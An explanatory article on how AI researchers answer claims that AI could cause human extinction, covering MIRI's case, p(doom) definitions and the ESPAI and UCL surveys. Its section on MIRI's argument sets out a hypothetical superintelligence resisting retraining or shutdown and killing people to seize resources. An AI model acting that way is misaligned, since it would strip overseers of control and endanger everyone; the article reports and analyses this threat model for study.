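# How AI researchers and technical experts respond to claims that AI will cause human extinction

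## The extinction claims and the researchers who answer them

People who build and study artificial intelligence disagree about whether it could cause human extinction, how likely that is, and what to do about it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the view that today's AI cannot cause humanity to lose control. The dispute concerns systems that AI companies hope to build but that do not exist yet. These are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which would be far more capable than any human in nearly all of them. The central technical problem is alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

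Warnings of human extinction from AI circulated for years among a small group of specialists. On 1 April 2022, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, announced its new strategy as "death with dignity". Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that this was ostensibly a joke. The warnings reached a much wider audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused AI developers of "gambling with our lives". Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

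### Four claims of different strength

Press coverage often treats the following four claims as one warning.

1. *Building superintelligence will kill everyone.* Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's co-founder and its president, argue this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives an outline.
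2. *Extinction has a stated probability.* Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported.
3. *The risk of extinction should be a global priority.* Hundreds of researchers and public figures signed a one-sentence statement to this effect in 2023, which put AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.
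4. *AI carries serious risks.* Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution" in September 2026 and warned that AI need not match humans at everything to be dangerous, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*.

The unqualified claim that superintelligence will kill everyone is an *unhedged* extinction claim, while one that gives extinction a probability or calls it possible is *hedged*.

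The book's title is unhedged, but its thesis is slightly narrower, since Yudkowsky and Soares restrict it to superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. In *The Problem*, a long statement of its case, MIRI writes that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, but also that its research leadership would put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. The gap between 90-odd per cent and certainty is small for most practical purposes, but it matters a good deal to a scientist deciding whether to endorse the claim.

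Hubinger's figure and the book's thesis are harder to compare than they look, because the thesis is conditional on someone building superintelligence and the figure is not. If we ignore other routes to extinction, then over any fixed period

$$P(\text{extinction}) = P(\text{built}) \times P(\text{extinction} \mid \text{built}).$$

Suppose one researcher thinks there is a 15% chance that anyone builds superintelligence this decade, and a 95% chance that it kills everyone if they do. A second researcher thinks there is a 95% chance that someone builds it this decade, and a 15% chance that it kills everyone if they do. Both arrive at about a 14% chance of extinction and could have written Hubinger's post, but only the first comes close to agreeing with Yudkowsky and Soares.

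Some statements are hedged but give no numerical estimate. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it "without more robust alignment". In that case, he wrote, "most people could die".

A person can accept the weakest claim, that AI carries serious risks, and dismiss the stronger ones. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a respondent to a University College London survey who was "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself" but about people deploying much stupider AI for their own benefit.

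### MIRI's argument and what it asks for

MIRI's case for the unhedged claim has four steps. First, AI will not stall at human level. Transistors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, developers can enlarge a system by adding chips, and the Go program AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player after three days of training. Second, a superintelligence will pursue goals, because carrying out a long project in an unpredictable world requires holding to an objective and working around obstacles, including attempts to retrain the system or switch it off. Third, the goals will be the wrong ones, because training adjusts how a system behaves without letting anyone choose which goals it ends up with. MIRI's analogy is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced creatures that crave junk food. Fourth, wrong goals in a superintelligence are lethal. Energy, raw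 materials and freedom from rivals help with almost any goal, a thesis philosophers call instrumental convergence. The system would therefore kill people to remove competitors, to take resources they need, or as a by-product of its building work, and it would be capable enough to succeed. Developers would get no second attempt, because good behaviour from a system too weak to take over is little evidence of how one strong enough to do so would behave.

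A critic needs to refute only one of these steps, so two researchers who both reject the conclusion may have entirely different objections. Where researchers disagree also depends partly on definitions. MIRI defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including military ones. It is then almost true by definition that such a system could defeat humanity if it tried, so the disagreement is about whether anyone will build one and what goals it would have.

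MIRI wants a worldwide halt to progress toward superintelligence until researchers know how to align it. It asks governments to begin with an "off switch", which its governance research agenda places before an internationally coordinated halt. MIRI's Malo Bourgon told Canadian members of parliament, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that an off switch would give governments the technical, institutional and legal means to impose strict limits if they later decided to. He said it would not mean shutting down all AI development.

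Members of the institute's governance team have drafted the treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation) and monitor those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times the $10^{24}$ limit. Nobody could keep more than 16 high-end AI chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities; 16 such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The coalition would also restrict research into better AI algorithms, but existing AI applications could stay in use. The halt could last decades, and the drafters concede that the political will for it does not exist.

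Scher and colleagues call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, so their case for the treaty does not depend on the claim that AI will cause extinction. They point out that regulators in the nuclear industry and elsewhere strictly regulate risks hundreds of times less likely. A reader who thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are wildly overconfident could still find that argument persuasive.

### Who counts as an expert

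"AI experts" can refer to at least four groups, and how each group formed affects what its members are likely to say about extinction.

Most surveys sample researchers who have published machine learning (ML) papers. One example is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run several times. These researchers are selected for publishing on the methods behind current AI, not for having an opinion about superintelligence, so they are the closest thing to a neutral technical sample. For the same reason, many of them may have thought little about the subject before being surveyed.

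Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He was speaking in a personal capacity, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, and he gave no figures. One might expect less concern among those who stay at AI companies, since anyone convinced that the technology will kill everyone has a strong reason not to take the job, or to leave it as Coxon did. Company staff see models that the public has not seen, but their employers also have money at stake, and critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour them.

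Selection effects are strongest among AI safety researchers, whose main work is preventing severe harm from AI systems, because few people devote a career to a danger they consider imaginary. This group could be expected to give high estimates of the risk whether or not the danger is real, so the number of researchers who do is weak evidence. Their arguments deserve more weight, since they have usually spent the most time on the question.

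Engineers and security specialists keep AI products running and defend them against attack. Many never publish, so a survey that recruits through conference papers will miss them. Because they deal with faults and human attackers every day, their answers might well focus on those.

The groups overlap. Hubinger is both a safety researcher and an AI company employee. Coxon, who worked on the initial large-scale training of models, is a "researcher" in the headline of Nolan's article and an "engineer" in its first sentence.

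### Probability, worry, wording and policy

Even when everyone agrees on whom to ask, they can ask about four different things: how probable respondents think extinction is, how they rank that worry among their others, what wording they would sign, and what policy they support. Reports regularly infer one of these from another.

A hypothetical professor who works on medical imaging thinks there is a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction this century. She worries most about hospitals buying diagnostic software that nobody has tested properly, then about fraud, job losses and several other things, with extinction about ninth. She signed the 2023 statement because she thinks a 5% chance of everyone dying is more than enough to make it a priority, but she would refuse to endorse the claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. She opposes a worldwide halt, which she thinks governments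 could not verify, and favours compulsory testing of the largest models.

She sees a one-in-twenty chance of extinction and has signed an extinction warning, but extinction is not among her main concerns, and she rejects the safety movement's central demand. Readers of an accurate news story that reported only one of these positions would probably guess the other three wrong.

The mistake also occurs in print. The University College London team asked AI researchers "What worries you most about AI?", and about 3% named existential risk. Karanam's title for this finding asks whether researchers are concerned about the existential threat and answers that the "survey suggests not". The imaging professor would have been in the other 97% despite her 5% estimate. Scher and colleagues overstate their evidence in the opposite direction. They write of a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI is a significant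 threat, based partly on a survey in which 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance and 62% gave it less.

Policy is perhaps the easiest of the four to misread. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, but signing it does not show how likely a person thinks extinction is. Someone could put the probability near zero and still want a halt because they fear mass unemployment or war between states racing for an advantage. Scher and colleagues hope to win over such people.

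### What p(doom) refers to

Researchers often give their view as a single figure, their p(doom), which is the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The figure is ambiguous because some speakers count only the death of every human, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a future in which people survive but machines make the decisions.

*Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) lists several different quantities that people call p(doom). It can mean the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, or within 80 to 200 years. It can also mean the chance that we die shortly after AGI arrives, assuming it does, or the same for superintelligence. These probabilities could differ enormously, and people who dispute them are disputing different things. The chance that AI kills us within ten years depends heavily on whether current methods can reach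 AGI, while our chance of surviving superintelligence depends on how hard it is to align.

A commenter under King's post used two invented speakers, Alice and Bob, to show how badly people can misread each other's estimates of doom. Both think AI will very likely take control of the future away from humanity but is unlikely to kill everyone. Alice counts the loss of control as doom and reports 90%, while Bob counts only killing everyone and reports 5%, adding that AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob thinks humanity will almost certainly stay in control, when he has actually accepted losing control for the sake of progress.

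Real estimates are also hard to compare. Axios lists Hubinger's estimate alongside one from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Hubinger's estimate is for the death of all humans within ten years. Amodei's has no deadline and covers many outcomes that people would survive, so the two numbers don't show which of them is more worried about extinction.

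One person may also give two different estimates. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying that he would tell governments there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years, and also as saying in April 2024 that he thinks the existential risk is above 50%. The difference may come from King's distinction between the estimate a person reaches by their own reasoning and the one they settle on after allowing for what others think. Hinton does not claim much precision for either figure. Axios quotes him as telling CNN that anyone who gives such figures is "really just making a wild guess".

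When people at an AI company give a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction, they may mean that nobody knows the probability. People outside the company hear a measured risk, as they would if an aircraft maker announced a 10% chance of a crash. A survey cannot turn guesses into measurements, but the people who write it can at least specify the outcome and the date they are asking about.

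## Probabilities of extinction that researchers give in surveys

The largest collection of extinction estimates from ML researchers comes from ESPAI, which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that the 2024 results were "coming soon", but they had not appeared by June 2026. The latest published answers are therefore from October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

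For the 2023 wave, AI Impacts looked up everyone who had published the year before at six leading venues: the three main machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), two broader AI conferences (AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). Invitations reached 18,459 people, and 2,778 of them (15%) answered at least one question. For the 2022 wave, AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 (17%) replied. The 2016 wave drew on the same two conferences.

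The 2023 survey invitation described its topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It offered $50 because a pilot had shown that payment substantially increased replies.

### Four questions about extinction

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports answers to four relevant questions. One went to all respondents, who were told to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point. They then divided a total probability of 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

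Near the end of the survey, each respondent also received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. All three began "What probability do you put on" and named the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause and the deadline:

- One gave the cause as "future AI advances" and set no deadline.
- Another gave it as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", again with no deadline.
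- The last returned to "future AI advances" but added "within the next 100 years".

The table combines figures from the journal article with the means from its preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

| Question in the 2023 wave | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
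| The same outcome from loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same outcome from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The loss-of-control question got higher estimates than the general one in both 2022 and 2023. It ought to have got lower ones, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction. AI Impacts randomly assigned the two questions to different respondents, and the 2023 samples were large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Naming a mechanism probably made extinction easier to imagine.

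The long-run question had the lowest mean of the four. One would expect it to have the highest, because it assumes that machines will outperform people at everything, and "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and disempowerment. Perhaps respondents gave the worst outcome a lower probability because they had to divide 100% among five outcomes.

Forecasts of when AI will reach human level were even less stable. Respondents in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better than people by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance for every *occupation* until 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. The difference between a 5% and a 10% median is probably noise from the wording.

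The median probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad long-run outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The surveys give mixed evidence on whether researchers became less worried between 2022 and 2023. The mean for that outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. But the mean answers to direct questions about extinction changed little, going from 15.7% to 16.2% for AI advances in general and from 20.5% to 19.4% for loss of control. Only about 150 people answered each of these questions in 2022, so the surveys could have missed a modest change. Researchers became less hopeful after 2016, with the median probability of an extremely good outcome falling from 20% to 10%.

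A 2019 survey found a median lower than 5%. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked NeurIPS and ICML authors a very similar long-run question. They got 373 answers, and the median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%.

No ESPAI question is about extinction alone, so the headline figures are best read as estimates for extinction or something about as bad. AI Impacts chose the broader wording to include futures that amount to the end of humanity even though some people are still alive. Grace acknowledges that the survey therefore cannot show how much of the probability is for literal extinction. She suspects that the fraction may be low, since some respondents wrote that they had other dangers in mind.

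### How the same answers produce opposite headlines

Suppose ten researchers answer one of these questions with 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 60%. The median, which is the midpoint once the answers are in order, is 5%. The mean is 11.8%, because the person who said 60% pulls it up; without that one answer it would be 6.4%. An editor could choose among several headlines:

- "Most AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of extinction" (six of the ten do).
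- "AI researchers put extinction risk at 12% on average" (though eight of the ten gave a lower figure).
- "Four in ten AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction or worse odds."
- "Nine in ten AI researchers think AI will probably not wipe us out" (only one thinks extinction likelier than not).

All of these are accurate, but a reader would think the field was alarmed after seeing only the first and relaxed after seeing only the last.

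Small differences in wording also matter. Four of the ten gave 10% *or more*, but only two gave *more than* 10%. Grace and colleagues write in one place that 41% to 51% of respondents gave a "greater than 10%" chance, but their chart counts everyone who gave 10% or higher. Because 10% is a popular round number, the share who gave more than 10% could be much smaller.

The press made a worse mistake with the 2023 results by presenting the middle answer as a shared belief. In January 2024, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines announced in various forms that researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Only two of the ten imaginary researchers think the chance is 5%, and the others' answers range from no risk at all to more likely than not. The real answers also varied widely, with the middle half of responses to the general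 extinction question spanning 19 percentage points. The headlines also left out disempowerment. TIME's *Katja Grace* more carefully reported that a majority of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to human extinction or similarly severe outcomes.

In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Of these respondents, 48% still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so expecting a good outcome doesn't necessarily mean being unworried about extinction.

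### Objections to the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected that respondents had to assume, for some questions, that machines will one day outperform people at every task. Not every researcher accepts this assumption, and he argued that once respondents make it, almost any result could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents analyze the risks carefully before they answer.

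Dietterich's complaint about the assumption applies to only one of the four extinction questions. The other three are about AI advances or advanced AI systems, so a respondent who thinks human-level machines are impossible can answer 0%. On average, respondents gave higher estimates for these three than for the question containing the assumption. The assumption may still have influenced those estimates, because respondents read it before they reached any of the three.

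His doubt about careful analysis is harder to answer, and Grace largely concedes it. She writes that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and that people should treat them as rough estimates. But she replies that people have often said nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and that even a rough guess is enough to show this is false. She adds that governments rely on guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes them down. Her argument seems right, and it supports the claim that many researchers take the danger seriously, but it gives little support to the claim that the danger is about 5%.

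Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He said that it emphasises "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how extinction would happen, or what the hypothetical AI could do and when. He considers this vagueness dangerous because it draws attention away from more urgent, existing problems.

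Grace replied that at least one survey should measure whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that this need not displace other questions. She said different worries "all add together as an emphasis to be careful". The survey did ask about more ordinary harms, such as misinformation and inequality, and half of the respondents considered these before they saw any mention of extinction.

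Van Erven is right that the questions are vague, and the mismatched answers suggest that respondents interpreted them differently. But more detail would not necessarily have lowered the estimates, because the only version that names a mechanism got the highest ones.

Some critics also distrust the survey because AI Impacts has taken money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that counts AI among the main threats to humanity's survival. Grace said that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct, and that views at AI Impacts vary more than outsiders think. The wording of every question and the anonymised answers are public, so readers can check the survey themselves rather than rely on her word.

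### The people who did not answer

Refusals like Dietterich's can cause non-response bias. If sceptics ignore the invitation and worried researchers fill in the survey, the results will exaggerate the field's concern. In 2023, only 15% of the researchers invited responded, so the bias could be large. Of those who responded, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 9%, if all the non-respondents would have answered below 5%, to about 94%, if they would all have answered 5% or more.

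AI Impacts has fairly good evidence that worried researchers did not dominate the sample. The invitation did not mention risk, so most recipients had no obvious reason to expect questions about extinction. About 15% of people who opened the survey left without answering anything, but they saw at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. If mentions of extinction put sceptics off, more of them would probably have left when they reached one.

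A more direct test is to compare respondents by how much they said they had previously thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. About 10% called it a particular interest. Grace looked separately at people who had thought about it only a little or very little. Their median probability for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey to promote it, so enthusiasts probably do not account for the 5% median.

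This test does not rule out the opposite problem, that committed sceptics refuse to take part. An informal poll by AI Impacts suggested that they might make up about a tenth of non-respondents, though Grace thinks even that is unlikely. Suppose that figure is right, all of these sceptics would have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. The share who give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance then falls from 58% to 53%, and the median does not change. The share giving at least 5% falls below half if sceptics make up more than about one in six non-respondents.

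The one-in-six figure comes from just twelve people. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined its survey a link through which they could explain why. Twelve out of tens of thousands did so, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. That sample is too small to support much of a conclusion in either direction. However many sceptics plausibly refused the survey, it would still be true that many researchers see a substantial risk, but it might not be true that most give at least 5%.

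Other researchers may be too busy. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she does not generally respond to strangers' emails asking her to do more work. She guessed correctly that the survey would attract more junior people. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that authors with over 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee.

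This may distort the results, depending on how one measures seniority. Among respondents with at least 10,000 citations, 56% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, almost the same as in the full sample. Among those who had spent 20 years or more in their field, 48% did. AI Impacts concludes that seniority had little effect. That is true of citations, but the ten-point gap for the longest-serving researchers is not trivial. It also runs against the pattern at Anthropic, where Samuel Marks said more senior staff were more concerned.

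Mitchell also complained that the survey left out AI ethics conferences. A higher response rate would not fix this, because people who publish only at those conferences never received an invitation.

### Percentages and odds

Asking for a percentage may inflate the answers. Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2023 with a question about the risk of human extinction. When they asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they first listed the odds of some unlikely events, such as death by lightning (1 in 300,000), and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

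Karger's team measured this effect in college graduates from the general public, not in AI researchers. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to their respondents, though they expect technical training to weaken it. If the effect were as strong in researchers, the 5% median would be almost no evidence of what they believe.

Grace gives two reasons to doubt that people who answer 5% mean a minuscule chance. First, someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to write a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see why they would write 5%. It is also unclear what the many answers of 10% or 50% would mean if 5% meant something minuscule. Second, people who have thought a lot about the subject have presumably seen comparisons with other rare events, yet their estimates are similar to everyone else's or somewhat higher.

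The point about whole numbers is persuasive, but it only deals with rounding. In the ten-answer example, replacing both zeros and the 1% with one in a million would leave the median at 5% and lower the mean from 11.8% to 11.7%. Karger's result is more troubling than rounding because it suggests that many people have no settled estimate and that their answers depend on the form of the question. The point about experienced respondents is weaker, because people who already thought the risk was high had more reason to think about it a lot.

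The cause of the effect is also unclear, because the second version both changed the answer format and added examples. Grace knows of only one study that has found the effect. ESPAI already assigns different wordings to random groups, so a future wave could test whether the effect occurs among ML researchers by giving one group the odds version.

### Narrower questions and newer panels

Karger and colleagues also ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 that asked about extinction alone. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events, was 0.38%. It is hard to say which group deserves more trust, because superforecasters know less about AI and AI experts have no special record as forecasters. Both medians are below ESPAI's 5%, as one would expect if part of that 5% is for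 disempowerment.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed a panel in May and June 2026 on the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

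The answers to this question put a rough ceiling on the probability respondents would give for extinction, though it doesn't ask about extinction directly. Anyone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI swiftly kills everyone must also think there is at least a 10% chance that it kills a tenth of humanity. The ceiling does not cover permanent disempowerment, which might kill nobody. The fivefold difference between the scenarios also suggests that some of the spread in ESPAI comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve rather than about how dangerous advanced AI would be.

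Opinion may have changed in other ways since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In ESPAI's 2023 wave, only 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% preferred faster progress. The surveys' questions differed, though, and researchers can want a slowdown for reasons unrelated to extinction.

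### Why safety leaders give higher estimates

In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering of leaders and thinkers in the field, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, and nine gave 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median in most of ESPAI's questions.

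The comparison is inexact because the summit's question did not restrict the cause to AI. One respondent said that most of their probability of full extinction came from events such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. As with ESPAI, it would be wrong to describe the median as a "25% chance of extinction".

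Most of the gap probably comes from who took part. Safety researchers are a self-selected group, and the organisers accept that they tended to invite people with a shared outlook on existential risk. In ESPAI's 2023 survey, about one in ten respondents, roughly 270 people, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance. If the safety field recruited only from that group, the median safety researcher would give at least 25% without anyone having changed their mind.

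That doesn't show the safety leaders are wrong, since their arguments may still be good. ESPAI respondents who had thought more about smarter-than-human machines tended to give somewhat higher estimates. Studying the subject may make people more worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study it. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations by surveying each person only once.

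## What researchers say worries them most

In summer 2024, a University College London (UCL) team surveyed AI researchers and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words, and 3.4% of the answers named existential risk.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) recruited survey participants for *What are AI researchers worried about?* through arXiv, an online repository where researchers post papers, often before a journal publishes them. They collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four subject areas: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language. Those papers had 165,226 authors. The team emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and offered no payment. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the analysis covers 4,260 responses.

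This group is broader than the one ESPAI surveys. Authors did not need a paper at a leading conference to qualify, and they included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Three quarters said their job mostly involved AI, and 77% worked at universities or other research organisations.

Of the 4,260 respondents, 3,718 gave a written answer to the question about their main worry. The team tried sorting these answers with topic-modelling software, found it unhelpful and sorted them by hand. One member first sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 categories and assigned each answer up to three.

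Respondents most often named malicious use of AI as their main worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth, behind bias, privacy and AI's tendency to get things wrong. It also ranked below the worries that non-experts misunderstand AI (5.4%) and that people exaggerate what it can do (5.1%). One respondent complained that people either overhype AI or see it as evil in itself, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie".

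### Answers about losing control of AI

The 3.4% counts only answers that the coders placed under existential risk. Four other categories contain answers that might be about the same danger.

| Category | Share of answers | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Making high-stakes decisions with AI without knowing that it is "aligned with our interests" |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" |
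| Advanced AI | 2.0% | "I think the most interesting one is AGI." |
| Unspecified safety | 1.6% | "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety." |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | "Eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI becomes more capable and general |

The five categories add up to 12%, or roughly 450 people. The true share is probably lower, because some answers probably fell into more than one of the five. The percentages for all 51 categories add up to about 137, so the average answer had about 1.4 labels. Many of the answers also concern harms short of extinction. For example, someone could worry about handing decisions to a misaligned system because it would wrongly refuse people loans.

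Karanam, who did most of the coding, accepts that "the 3% figure doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI. She takes this as a sign that the language of existential risk has spread beyond Silicon Valley, though the fears remain "a small fraction of the picture".

The ranking depends a lot on how finely the coders divided the answers, so sixteenth place doesn't mean much. At 12%, the combined group would be bigger than any single category in the survey, but this doesn't show that losing control of AI is what worries researchers most, because the other categories are still split. Somewhere between 3% and 12% of answers concerned AI escaping human control, while nearly 25% mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use by people.

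The 12% also doesn't include every catastrophic worry. Someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a pandemic was presumably counted under malicious use. Karanam found that few of those who mentioned misuse described a particular case, so it is hard to know how many people had such fears.

### Belief in AGI

The survey only partly supports the explanation that the figure is low because most researchers don't expect AI to become powerful enough to threaten humanity. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AGI is inevitable, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and the rest did neither. About 5% of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype was the main worry for 2% of those who agreed and 10% of those who disagreed.

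The paper gives the 5% and 1% as a single pair of figures for "existential risk/alignment". Together, the two categories make up as much as 7.4% of all answers, which is more than either figure, so the pair presumably applies to each category separately. If so, about nine in ten of the people who thought AGI was inevitable still named something else.

Believers in AGI were also much more likely than other respondents to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Many of them seem to look forward to AGI. The question didn't give a date or define AGI, so others may expect it in a hundred years.

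O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to view AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. That is hard to accept as a description of the whole field, because half of their respondents think AGI is inevitable. It seems more likely that many researchers expect very capable AI but worry more about the people who will use it.

### Two teams criticise each other's surveys

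The paper's stated response rate of 7.6% is the share of invited authors who started the survey (7,595 people). Only 5.3% finished it (5,318 people), and the analysis uses 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of those invited. For comparison, 14% of the researchers invited to ESPAI's 2023 wave reached its last question.

In October 2025, Katja Grace wrote for AI Impacts that the UCL survey's methods looked worse than ESPAI's in most relevant ways. She cited its 4% response rate, the lack of any reported attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias, an opaque choice of whom to survey, and the exclusion of about 20% of completed surveys.

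Grace runs the rival survey, but most of these criticisms are fair. The 2026 paper compares respondents with the public, not with the researchers who ignored the invitation, and it acknowledges that some self-selection was likely. The complaint about opacity has less force now, because Grace was writing before the 2026 paper, which lists the subject areas, the dates and the number of authors at each stage. The paper also says that the team kept only completed surveys from people who had ticked a consent box. That may account for the missing 20%, though it would be odd for a thousand people to finish a survey without consenting to it.

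Non-response probably doesn't explain why so few people named existential risk. Even if researchers whose main worry is extinction were only a third as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share would be a little under 10%, which is still a small minority. There is no obvious reason to expect a bias that large, and these researchers could easily have been more likely to reply than others.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that, in ESPAI, AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and asks them to put a probability on an outcome it chose in advance. They think this reveals very little about how uncertain researchers are or how much they differ, and leaves respondents no room to describe the risks in another way. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

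The complaint about differences seems wrong, since ESPAI's published answers vary enormously. The complaint about uncertainty is stronger, because an answer of 5% looks the same in the data whether the respondent thought about it for a week or casually guessed. But the UCL question has a similar defect. It asks for only one worry, so the answers don't show whether extinction was a close second or never occurred to the respondent. The UCL team also has its own view about existential risk, and its paper presents the 3% as a "corrective" to what the team considers the AI safety field's preoccupation with speculative dangers.

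The open question has the clear advantage of not mentioning extinction, so the 3.4% who raised the subject did so unprompted. ESPAI respondents who gave a probability of extinction did so after reading a question that mentioned it.

### How 3% and 5% can both be true

ESPAI's 5% and UCL's 3% measure different things, so neither refutes the other, though people on each side of the argument about extinction tend to quote one as if it did. The 5% is the probability given by the median respondent, and the 3% is the proportion of answers that put existential risk first.

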